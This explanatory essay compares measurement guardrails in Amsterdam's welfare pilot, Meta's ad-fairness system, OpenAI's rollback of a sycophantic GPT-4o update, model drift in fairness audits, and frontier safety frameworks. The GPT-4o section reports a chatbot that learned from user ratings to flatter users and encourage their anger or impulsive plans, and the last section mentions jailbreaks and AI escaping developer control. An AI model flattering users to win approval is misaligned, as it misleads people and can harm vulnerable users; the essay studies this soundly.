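Critics can fairly say that the metrics failed, because Amsterdam did nearly everything that guides to responsible AI recommend and a good score on its chosen measure still didn't carry over to live use. Weerts thinks fairness methods often go wrong because they treat fairness as a constraint to satisfy and ignore what causes the disparity. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in her university's magazine, Cursor, she says of selecting equal numbers of men and women that "there are a billion ways to achieve that", many of which have little to do with why anyone wanted equality. Reweighting made the false positive shares match but didn't show whether the labels were right or why they differed by nationality. De Zwart doubts that governments should judge people this way at all, and would prefer an algorithm that looks for people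 who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

The pilot's metrics also worked as a guardrail. The city had said in advance that it would judge the pilot on bias and effectiveness. It measured both, got bad results on both, and stopped after a few months and about 1,600 applications. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its own welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. The accusations in the childcare benefits scandal went on for six years. Compared with those cases, Amsterdam's experiment looks like a fairly cheap way to find out that a system doesn't work. It cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

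The decision was a political judgement, not an automatic result of the metrics. Groot Wassink told the council that he "would have found it very difficult to justify" a pilot with such bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. A benefits algorithm had recently helped bring down the Dutch government, and a city without that history might have given the team its extra year on the same figures.

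Stopping the pilot also sent applicants back to caseworkers whose decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, finds this difficult because many of the objections to the model apply to the caseworkers too. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agrees that the old process discriminates and says the council had always pointed this out, but she never saw it as a reason to add an algorithm. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant whom the journalists interviewed, says nobody has tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

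## Fairness in advertising: Meta's court-ordered targets

Amsterdam's staff spent months measuring the bias in their fraud model, adjusting it and measuring again. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, built a system that does this automatically while an ad is running. It measures who has seen a housing ad, compares them with the people the advertiser was trying to reach, and changes the ad's bids to narrow the difference. A 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department required Meta to build the system, and the two sides then agreed on numerical targets for it. Meta met the targets in the published results. An independent test later confirmed that the system narrows the gaps, but found that ads also reached fewer people and cost more.

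### How a neutral ad gets a skewed audience

An advertiser chooses who is eligible to see an ad, but Meta's software decides which of those people actually see it. Whenever a user reaches a slot for an ad, the software holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for each ad's score:

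total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Suppose a landlord bids $5 per click on an ad aimed at everyone in a city. Meta predicts that 2% of women and 1% of men will click, and the quality score adds 1 cent. The ad is worth 11 cents for a woman and 6 cents for a man. If the best rival ad is worth 8 cents for both, Meta shows the landlord's ad to every woman and no men. Real predictions and rival ads vary from person to person, so the skew is usually less extreme.

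Researchers have shown such skews by buying pairs of ads with identical targeting and comparing who saw them. Imana and colleagues credit a 2019 study by Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and others as the first to do this. It found skews by sex and race. Later audits found skews in ads for jobs and education too.

### The settlement

The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022, in its first case over algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. According to the department's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, the complaint challenged options that let advertisers pick audiences by protected traits such as race, a tool that found users resembling an advertiser's chosen group, and the ad delivery algorithms. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, stopped using the lookalike tool for housing ads,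 and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) left the numerical targets to be negotiated. If the department and Meta could not agree on them by the end of 2022, the settlement would lapse and the government could take Meta to court. They agreed in January 2023, after a short extension, and the settlement then ran until 27 June 2026.

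Meta had to report its results every four months. If it missed a target, it had to explain the likely cause and how it would fix the problem. After two misses in a row, either side could start a dispute process that might end with a judge imposing a remedy. New York City's hiring law, by contrast, requires employers to publish their ratios but not to improve them.

### How the system works

"Variance" here means the gap between two audiences, not the statistical quantity. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, with each person weighted by how many ads they saw. The other is the audience reached so far, which the system measures by each group's share of the ad's impressions (the number of times the ad was displayed to a user).

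The gap is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of shares:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|.

An invented ad shows the calculation for race.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible share | 60% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Delivered share | 70% | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| Difference (points) | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The differences add up to 20 points, so the variance is 10%. Moving 10% of the impressions from white users to the other groups would make the two audiences match.

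This measure can be low even when an ad reaches nobody in a small group. If Black users make up 10% of the eligible audience and none of them sees the ad, the impact ratio is zero, but the variance can be only 10%, which is within the looser of the settlement's two limits.

Meta knows most users' sex from their profiles but doesn't store their race. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census statistics on surnames and neighbourhoods to give the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. Meta assigns a group when the probability reaches 50%. It processes impressions in batches and adds random noise to each batch's totals so that nobody can infer one person's estimated race from them. This technique, called differential privacy, also makes the measured gap less exact.

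The system then corrects the gap by changing the ad's bids, as Meta's engineers explain in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). When a housing ad enters an auction, one model outputs yes or no on whether a higher bid would help balance the audience by sex, and another does the same for race. Each model uses the direction of the ad's latest gaps and a numerical summary of the user's behaviour, but not the user's own sex or race. The bid goes up only if both outputs are yes. Otherwise, in the more effective of two versions Meta tested, the bid goes down.

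In the landlord's case, multiplying the bid by 1.5 would make the ad worth 8.5 cents when the user is a man, enough to beat the 8-cent rival. Multiplying it by 0.6 would make the ad worth 7 cents when the user is a woman, so it would lose.

Meta compared both versions with its ordinary delivery in a two-week A/B test. The version that could raise or lower bids cut the share of ads with a gap above 10% by 76% for sex and 54% for race. The version that could only raise bids cut it by 54% for sex and 30% for race.

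### Targets and results

Each target limits the gap in a single ad and sets the minimum share of ads that must stay within that limit. A letter to the court from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set three deadlines in 2023, and the last targets then applied until the settlement ended. The table covers housing ads with at least 300 impressions.

| | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target, December 2023 onwards | Result, January–April 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
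|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, gap of 10% or less | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% | 87.6% | 93.7% |
| Sex, gap of 5% or less | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Race, gap of 10% or less | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% | 75.6% | 83.8% |
| Race, gap of 5% or less | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% | 52.1% | 64.0% |

For ads with more than 1,000 impressions, which are the vast majority, the final targets were slightly higher, and Meta beat those too. Results improved between the two periods, but the comparison isn't exact because Meta changed which ads it counted. In 2023 it counted only ads that started and finished within a four-month period, while from 2024 it counted every ad that finished in the period, including longer-running ones.

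The results come from Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and paid and the Justice Department approved. The figures in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) match Meta's exactly, as expected, because the firm applied the agreed formula to totals that Meta had supplied.

Guidehouse's other checks are more informative. It ran Meta's measuring process on 10 million simulated users and 10,000 simulated ads. Requiring 60% certainty in the race estimate instead of 50% raised the share of ads within the 10% limit by about two percentage points and lowered the share within the 5% limit by about the same amount. Guidehouse also counted all the real ads with the most doubtful data as failures, and Meta still passed.

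Guidehouse could not check whether Meta's totals were right. It had no data on individual users, and Imana and colleagues point out that it ran no test ads and received no information about costs.

### An outside test

Imana and colleagues bought 36 pairs of identical test ads and labelled only one ad in each pair as housing, which switches the system on. Leaving the label off a real housing ad would have broken Meta's rules, so they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each ad ran for a day on a $20 budget and got about 1,500 impressions.

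Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see their ads, so the researchers used North Carolina's public voter records, which list race. They uploaded lists of only Black voters from some parts of the state and only white voters from others, so where an ad was shown indicated the viewer's race.

Half of the pairs measured race. In all 18, the racial gap was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 the gap with the system was below 5%. Gaps by sex were small even without the system, at under 5% in 15 of 18 pairs.

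The researchers couldn't see the eligible shares that Meta used, so they estimated them by averaging the audiences of the ads that ran with the system on. This tends to make the system look good, because it compares those ads with their own average. But their estimate of 42% Black is close to the 43% they calculated separately from the number of voters of each race Meta had matched to real accounts, so the main finding is probably sound.

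On average, ads with the system on reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12.0% more per person reached. These figures are less certain for real housing ads, since the experiment included none. The two ads in each pair also ran on separate audiences to avoid competing with each other, so they may have faced different competition. The figures also include any other effect the housing label may have on delivery.

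### Levelling down

Levelling down means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without making anyone better off. Suppose an ad's eligible audience is half women and half men, and each person who sees the ad sees it once.

| | Women reached | Men reached | Total | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Levelling down | 400 | 400 | 800 | 0% |
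| Redistribution | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 0% |
| Levelling up | 600 | 600 | 1,200 | 0% |

The settlement's metric gives the last three outcomes the same perfect score. It sets no minimum for the total, so it does not discourage the first of those three.

Imana and colleagues looked for levelling down in the six pairs that used the hair-product ad, which normally goes mostly to Black users and women. In four pairs, the ad reached fewer Black and fewer white users, or fewer women and fewer men. In a fifth, one group's exposure fell substantially without a matching gain for the other. Six pairs for one product can't establish how often this happens to housing ads, but they show that an ad can meet the target this way.

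The likely reason is that the system makes an ad skip people it could have reached cheaply and compete harder for others on the same budget. The voting rule may add to this, because the version that can also lower bids does so whenever the two models disagree.

How much levelling down matters depends on what the ad offers. Only one household can rent a particular flat, so showing the ad to fewer people may change who gets the flat without leaving more people unhoused. A university or lender may have room for more applicants, in which case showing its ad to fewer people deprives some of an opportunity without giving it to anyone else.

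The loss can be avoided. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons with Meta's system, this reached more people in each group at a lower cost. Advertisers would find this hard to do themselves, because they often don't know their audience's race and Meta bars them from targeting housing ads by gender. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split the budgets itself, but it would then have to sort individual users by estimated race, which its current design tries to avoid. Splitting a budget equally also doesn't guarantee equal numbers of impressions.

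A simpler change would be to add a second guardrail, such as a rule that the correction must not reduce an ad's total impressions. The researchers recommend either this or having Meta bear some of the cost.

### What the targets left out

The metric counts impressions rather than people. In an example from Imana and colleagues, an ad has a variance of zero when 100 men each see it once and one woman sees it 100 times. They want the settlement's measure to count how many different people see an ad.

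The targets also give every ad equal weight, whatever its size. The researchers examined about 33,000 political ads with 1.3 billion impressions, as a stand-in for housing ads. The target for race lets 19% of ads exceed the 10% limit. If those were the largest 19%, they would account for 79% of all impressions. Nothing in the study suggests that Meta exempted large ads, but Guidehouse's pass rates can't rule it out. Separate results for small and large ads would show whether it did.

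Meta's engineers defend using the eligible audience as the baseline, arguing that Meta already restricts how housing advertisers can target people and that the baseline doesn't depend on the ranking algorithm under test. But advertisers can still influence the baseline through their targeting. If a landlord advertises only in a mostly white region, the eligible audience is mostly white, and an ad whose viewers have the same racial mix gets a perfect score.

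The legal targets applied only to housing ads in the United States, including ads for mortgages, home insurance and appraisals, and only to those with at least 300 impressions. They covered sex and race or ethnicity, although the Fair Housing Act also protects religion, disability and family status, among other traits. The system excluded education ads, despite the earlier evidence of skewed delivery.

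Meta went further than the settlement required. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), its vice president of civil rights says that companies "cannot wait for consensus" on algorithmic fairness before acting. By October 2023 Meta had extended the system to job and credit ads in the United States and was about to extend it to housing and job ads in Canada. It later planned to add ads for insurance and other financial products in early 2025.

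The voluntary version seems to be much weaker. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as housing, about 43–44% of its impressions went to Black users. With a job or credit label the figure was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% with no label, and the gap stayed above 10%. The test covered one ad and three audiences, and Meta never promised to meet the housing targets outside housing. But an employer or applicant who read Meta's announcement could reasonably have expected more.

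### After June 2026

Unless the parties agreed to an extension, the settlement ended on 27 June 2026, as did Meta's obligation to meet the targets and pay for a reviewer. It is unclear whether they extended it or whether Meta has kept the system running. The Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*, was last updated in January 2025, and the latest results it lists are for May to August 2024.

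The government also has less leverage than it had in 2022, because when the system launched it gave up the claims in its original complaint. It may also be less interested in the subject, because the suit relied partly on disparate impact, which federal agencies have been backing away from since 2025.

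## Releasing a chatbot update: GPT-4o in April 2025

A company updating a chatbot decides once whether to release the new version, whereas Meta's system for housing ads adjusts continuously towards a fixed target. A/B tests supply much of the evidence for the release decision. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after users in an A/B test had responded well to it. Four days later the company started withdrawing the update because the chatbot had become sycophantic. It flattered and agreed with users too readily, and sometimes encouraged their anger or impulsive plans.

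### How an A/B test decides a release

Spotify's guardrail test, which requires evidence that a metric has not fallen by more than a tolerated amount, is one part of a longer rule. Schultzberg and colleagues recommend releasing a change only if it meets four conditions:

- At least one success metric has improved significantly.
- Every guardrail metric has stayed within its tolerated loss.
- No metric has become significantly worse.
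- The experiment has passed its quality checks, such as having groups of the expected size.

The result for each metric comes with a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true effect. In *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, Schultzberg gives the example of a shop that will accept a fall in sales of at most 1%. A change passes only if the whole interval lies above −1%. A change with an interval from −3% to +2% fails, even though there is no clear evidence that sales fell. Testing on more users narrows the interval, but halving its width takes about four times as many users.

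Schultzberg thinks the main benefit comes from choosing a guardrail's limit, because the team has to state how much of one thing it would give up for another. Guardrails also change decisions at Spotify, where they trigger rollbacks in 42% of experiments.

Each extra guardrail makes it harder for a good change to pass. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, its chance of passing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. To keep the overall chance of releasing a good change at 80%, Schultzberg and colleagues would design the success test and the ten guardrail tests so that a good change has a 98% chance of passing each one. That takes a much larger experiment.

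### A rare harm in a small test

Suppose an update raises the number of users who suffer some harm from 1.0 to 1.5 per 1,000. With 10,000 users in each group, the team would expect about 10 cases with the old version and 15 with the new one. For rare events, the standard error of the difference is roughly the square root of the total number of cases, so

z = (15 − 10) / √(15 + 10) = 1.

Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. The table shows what the same increase would typically look like in larger tests.

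| Users in each group | Cases, old version | Cases, new version | 95% confidence interval for the rise per 1,000 | Clear evidence of harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 15 | −0.5 to 1.5 | No |
| 80,000 | 80 | 120 | 0.15 to 0.85 | Yes |
| 400,000 | 400 | 600 | 0.35 to 0.65 | Yes |

Even with 80,000 users in each group, the test would miss the increase about one time in five. A guardrail that tolerated a rise of at most 0.2 per 1,000 would block the update in all three tests, because every interval extends above 0.2. But with 10,000 users it would also block nearly every harmless update. The team would need about 390,000 users in each group for a harmless update to have an 80% chance of passing.

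A harm too rare to show up in a test can still affect many people. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. At that scale, an update that harmed an extra 0.5 users per 1,000 each week would have harmed 250,000 more people.

Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *A Dirty Dozen*, describe a similarly weak test on Microsoft's MSN.com. Page views per user rose by 0.5%, a meaningful amount for the site, but the experiment could reliably detect only changes of 7.8% or more. For both guardrail and success metrics, they advise making tests large enough to have at least an 80% chance of detecting any change that matters.

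### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains an existing model on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

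The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of each user, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the problem, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI's account includes no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

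The company checked the update in four ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Responses to fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no problem |
| Hands-on testing | Conversations between the model and experienced staff, known as "vibe checks" | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off |
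| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of the release checks specifically tracked sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Nobody had told the hands-on testers to look for sycophancy either, and some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

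OpenAI gave good metrics more weight than a few testers' unfavorable impressions and finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

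### Misreadings and missing metrics

Some metrics give a wrong reading. In another MSN.com experiment that Dmitriev and colleagues describe, links opened in a new tab, and the home page's average load time rose by 8.3% even though the page had not become slower. Users no longer pressed the back button to return to it, so the average included far fewer quick reloads. Analysts could correct the figure by comparing only page loads of the same kind.

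No such correction would have fixed the GPT-4o test. The test users apparently liked the new model, and a larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident of that. The company's mistake was to treat their approval as evidence that the model was good for them. OpenAI did not measure sycophancy in its release process, so nothing in the data could contradict the favourable result.

The ratings were also a poor independent check because OpenAI had used the same kind of feedback to train the model. A model that learns to get thumbs-ups should do well in a test that counts them, whether its answers are better or just more flattering.

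A longer test might have helped. In its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which Dmitriev and colleagues show can be misleading. When Microsoft's Edge browser prompted users to add a shortcut to a favourite site, clicks on shortcuts rose by 2.1%, but the effect vanished after the first visit. ChatGPT's users might also have tired of the praise. However, a longer test of preferences would still have missed harm to people who kept enjoying the praise.

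Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's account of the same name, says the company's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks. OpenAI largely agrees and calls the release "the wrong call". The testers turned out to be right, but it is hard to know how much weight their concerns deserved at the time. "Slightly off" is a vague complaint, and OpenAI has not said how often testers felt the same about updates that turned out to be fine. If they felt that way about most updates, letting them block releases would stop nearly all of them. A less disruptive response would have been to delay the release for a few days, ask the testers what was bothering them and write a test for it.

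### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress. It also committed to blocking releases based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. It promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and to explain the known limitations of even small updates.

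With its next major model, GPT-5, OpenAI had the missing sycophancy metric both before release and in live use. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the first published scores, 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

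OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. This is a direct way to reduce the behaviour, but it carries the same risk as the thumbs-up ratings, because a model can learn to score well without improving in ways the scoring method doesn't capture. The A/B result is better evidence because it comes from real conversations, although it depends on how OpenAI identified sycophantic responses. The system card's section on sycophancy includes the metric but doesn't give a score that would block a release.

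The rollback left OpenAI's most sycophantic model in ChatGPT. OpenAI meant to retire GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but kept it available until February 2026. Silberling (2026) reports in the TechCrunch article *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that GPT-4o still had the company's highest sycophancy score and featured in several lawsuits over self-harm and delusions.

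### Counting conversations about distress

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, this comes to about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two. The groups overlap, so the figures cannot be added together.

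To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each kind of conversation, reviewed them with clinicians and searched ChatGPT's traffic for matches. It warns that the results are sensitive to the method, since detecting most of the real cases means accepting some false alarms. If a system flags a share q of users, has sensitivity s and has a false positive rate f, the true rate is

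(q − f) / (s − f).

Suppose the 0.07% is the share of users that OpenAI's system flagged, and the system catches 80% of real cases. If its false positive rate is 0.01%, the true rate would be 0.075%, or 600,000 people in crisis. If its false positive rate is 0.05%, the true rate would be 0.025%, or 200,000 people. A difference of only 0.04 percentage points in the false positive rate changes the estimate by a factor of three.

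OpenAI also tested whether an updated version of GPT-5 responded better to such conversations. The first two columns below compare the update with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, and the last compares it with GPT-4o.

| Type of conversation | Failures in automated tests | Estimated drop in failures in real traffic | Drop in failures according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% to 8% | 65% | 39% |
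| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | about 80% | 42% |

All three methods found an improvement, but its size varied greatly. The automated tests use deliberately difficult conversations, so their failure rates don't describe ordinary use. For the clinicians' figures, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses, and pairs of them agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71–77% of the time. Two people who each rejected half the responses at random would agree 50% of the time, so the experts did share a standard, but a loose one. A score of 92% in an automated test means that 92% of responses matched OpenAI's written definitions, and individual clinicians might accept a smaller or larger share.

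OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. By August 2026, it was running its safety tests, including those for mental health, at the lowest reasoning settings available, because most people use ChatGPT that way.

The company has also found a partial substitute for large A/B tests. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, OpenAI estimated how often the model would break its content policies in conversations resembling real traffic, without exposing users to the new model. The company acknowledges that traffic changes over time and that it can't fully recreate the conditions of live use. In its earlier research, the method could predict very large increases in violations, but not small ones like the rise from 1.0 to 1.5 per 1,000.

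In at least one case since, OpenAI has treated safety as the goal and user preference as the guardrail, the reverse of the GPT-4o decision. When it tested "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time, it checked that they did not make everyday chats worse and found no meaningful difference in user preference.

### Sycophancy measurements in 2026

In the broadest recent comparison, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. The messages covered 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, with one message from each side of the choice. On average, the models were about as sycophantic as the chatbot in their own experiment, which was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Sycophancy had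 not increased over time.

The experiment, which had 1,500 participants, suggests that a high sycophancy score does not always mean harm. Talking to the chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would drive them apart. The chatbot's advice was slanted, but it still contained useful facts and counterarguments. A version instructed to be more sycophantic reduced this convergence but did not leave people further apart than they were with no chatbot. These are average effects on fairly ordinary decisions, and they may not hold for someone with delusions who talks to a chatbot for weeks.

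Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, whereas OpenAI's test users liked the April update. This may be because the two chatbots were sycophantic in different ways. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separates several aspects of sycophancy and finds that people view excitement favourably but not obsequiousness. A sycophantic update could therefore do well in an A/B test if it made the chatbot more excited rather than more obsequious.

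Benchmarks split the behaviour in other ways, and a model could do well on one and badly on another. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, the second how often it repeats the user's opinion, and the third how far it protects the user's self-image in social and moral dilemmas. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a fourth, which measures how quickly a model gives in under sustained pressure.

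The scores also use different scales. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports a mean of 1.60 across 8,830 responses from several generations of Google's Gemini models, where higher is worse. Nobody can compare that score with GPT-5's 0.052 or with Conlon and Schwardmann's 29 percentage points. For now, the most sensible approach is for a company to set its limit relative to its previous model's score on the same test. Doing so would at least have given OpenAI a warning in April 2025.

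### When an audit of a hosted model expires

Many organisations build tools on models run by companies such as OpenAI. These organisations may test a model carefully before adopting it, but they don't control when it changes. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT during the model's first year, all under the same name.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how long a fairness audit of such a model remains accurate. Each model acted as a venture investor, reading a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then deciding whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in university and in name, which signalled gender and origin. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls to models from five providers. A single run tested each of 216 founder profiles 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls.

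Only one of the four models in the first audit was still available from the same source a year later.

| Model audited in September 2025 | What happened to it | Notice promised | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Still available, with shutdown set for January 2027 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | Shut down in June 2026 | None stated | 3.5 months |
| Mistral Large 2411 (Mistral) | Retired in May 2026 | 6 months | 3 months |
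| DeepSeek-V3.1 (hosted by Together AI) | Removed from the service Facchini used in May 2026 | 2–3 weeks | Only a removal date |

Facchini calls the replacement or removal of a model "product drift". A model can be replaced while its name stays the same. Since 8 October 2026, requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this in its changelog, but the model's responses don't show it. In "version drift", which is subtler, the model stays the same but the provider changes its safety filters, infrastructure or default settings.

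GPT-4.1 may be an example of version drift. In 2025, it gave founders from elite universities investments that were 0.47 standard deviations larger than those it gave other founders. A year later, with an identical prompt, the gap was 0.37. The advantage for founders with French names fell from 0.30 to zero. Across all nine effects in the audit, the pattern changed more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), although no single change passed the strictest test. The cause remains uncertain because the 2025 records don't identify which model answered.

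The preference for founders from elite universities lasted much better, appearing in every model and every run of the original pitch. Facchini doesn't claim that this is unfair, since the preference might be economically justified. A tendency can persist across models while its size and form change, and DeepSeek's newer model shows why that matters for a guardrail.

| Gap between founders from elite and other universities | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V4 |
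|---|---|---|
| Share who received funding | 7 points | 33 points |
| Average amount among those funded | €30,435 | €9,403 |
| Average amount among all founders | €31,421 | €75,055 |

A guardrail metric that tracked the gap only among funded founders would have shown a large improvement, even though the overall gap more than doubled. Facchini therefore recommends auditing both the decision to invest and the amount invested.

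Facchini proposes that customers repeat audits after certain events instead of on fixed dates. A customer would repeat the audit when the provider announces a model's retirement, redirects requests to another model, or returns responses with a new "fingerprint", a code that identifies the system that produced them. Customers would therefore need to choose a fixed version where one exists and record which model answered each request. Facchini also wants providers to identify the model in every response and give binding notice of changes. None of the contracts in the study guaranteed a stable model, and none of the stated notice periods lasted a year, which is how long an employer can rely on a bias audit under New York City's hiring law.

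Event triggers will miss changes that nobody announces. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, while the service kept reporting the same model name. Facchini ran each model only twice, so the rise could be ordinary variation, but a customer relying on announcements would not have known to check.

Regular spot checks can fill part of that gap. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes a test of whether a hosted model still matches a trusted copy. The tester sends fixed prompts to the hosted model many times, sorts the answers into categories and checks whether their frequencies differ from the copy's by more than chance would explain. Customers of a closed model usually have no trusted copy, but they could compare new answers with their own earlier ones. A mismatch would show that something had changed, and a full audit could then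 establish whether the model had become less fair.

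## Catastrophic risk: safety thresholds at frontier AI companies

OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days. A rollback would come too late for some harms, such as an AI model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have therefore published safety frameworks. A framework describes in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what protection the company would then need. Twelve companies published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul. A California law, SB 53, now requires large developers to publish one, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework.

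### Pairs of thresholds

Ideally, a framework contains pairs of thresholds, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. One threshold is for risk and the other for safeguards. If a model reaches the first, the company's safeguards must meet the second, and if they can't, the company pauses development or deployment until they can. An invented pair might read:

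- If the model helps untrained people complete more than 20% of a practice weapons exercise,
- then the safeguards must let through fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests for such help.

The company also has to explain why the second figure is strict enough. If 2,000 such requests arrive each year, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 lets two through, and the company has to decide whether it can accept two.

Real frameworks rarely contain such numbers. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research group SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria. Eight scored 10% or less for quantitative risk thresholds, meaning they barely mentioned them or didn't mention them at all. None scored above 10% for quantitative safeguards against misuse. No company set a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. Many frameworks use phrases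 such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift counts.

OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is one of the more exact ones. It applies when a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. xAI, the maker of Grok, specified an amount of harm of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. But neither xAI nor any other company said how likely such an attack would have to be before the risk became unacceptable.

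These scores describe documents from 2025, and a company may do more or less than it promises in its framework. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which had decades of accidents to learn from. A threshold can also be precise and still be far too high. When nobody knows how to measure the danger, a company may be more honest to leave the threshold vague, though outsiders then can't tell when a model has crossed it.

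Companies can also change their own safety standards. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published that August, omitted the thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, both included clauses that let them judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do, so one company's lapse could lower the standard for others.

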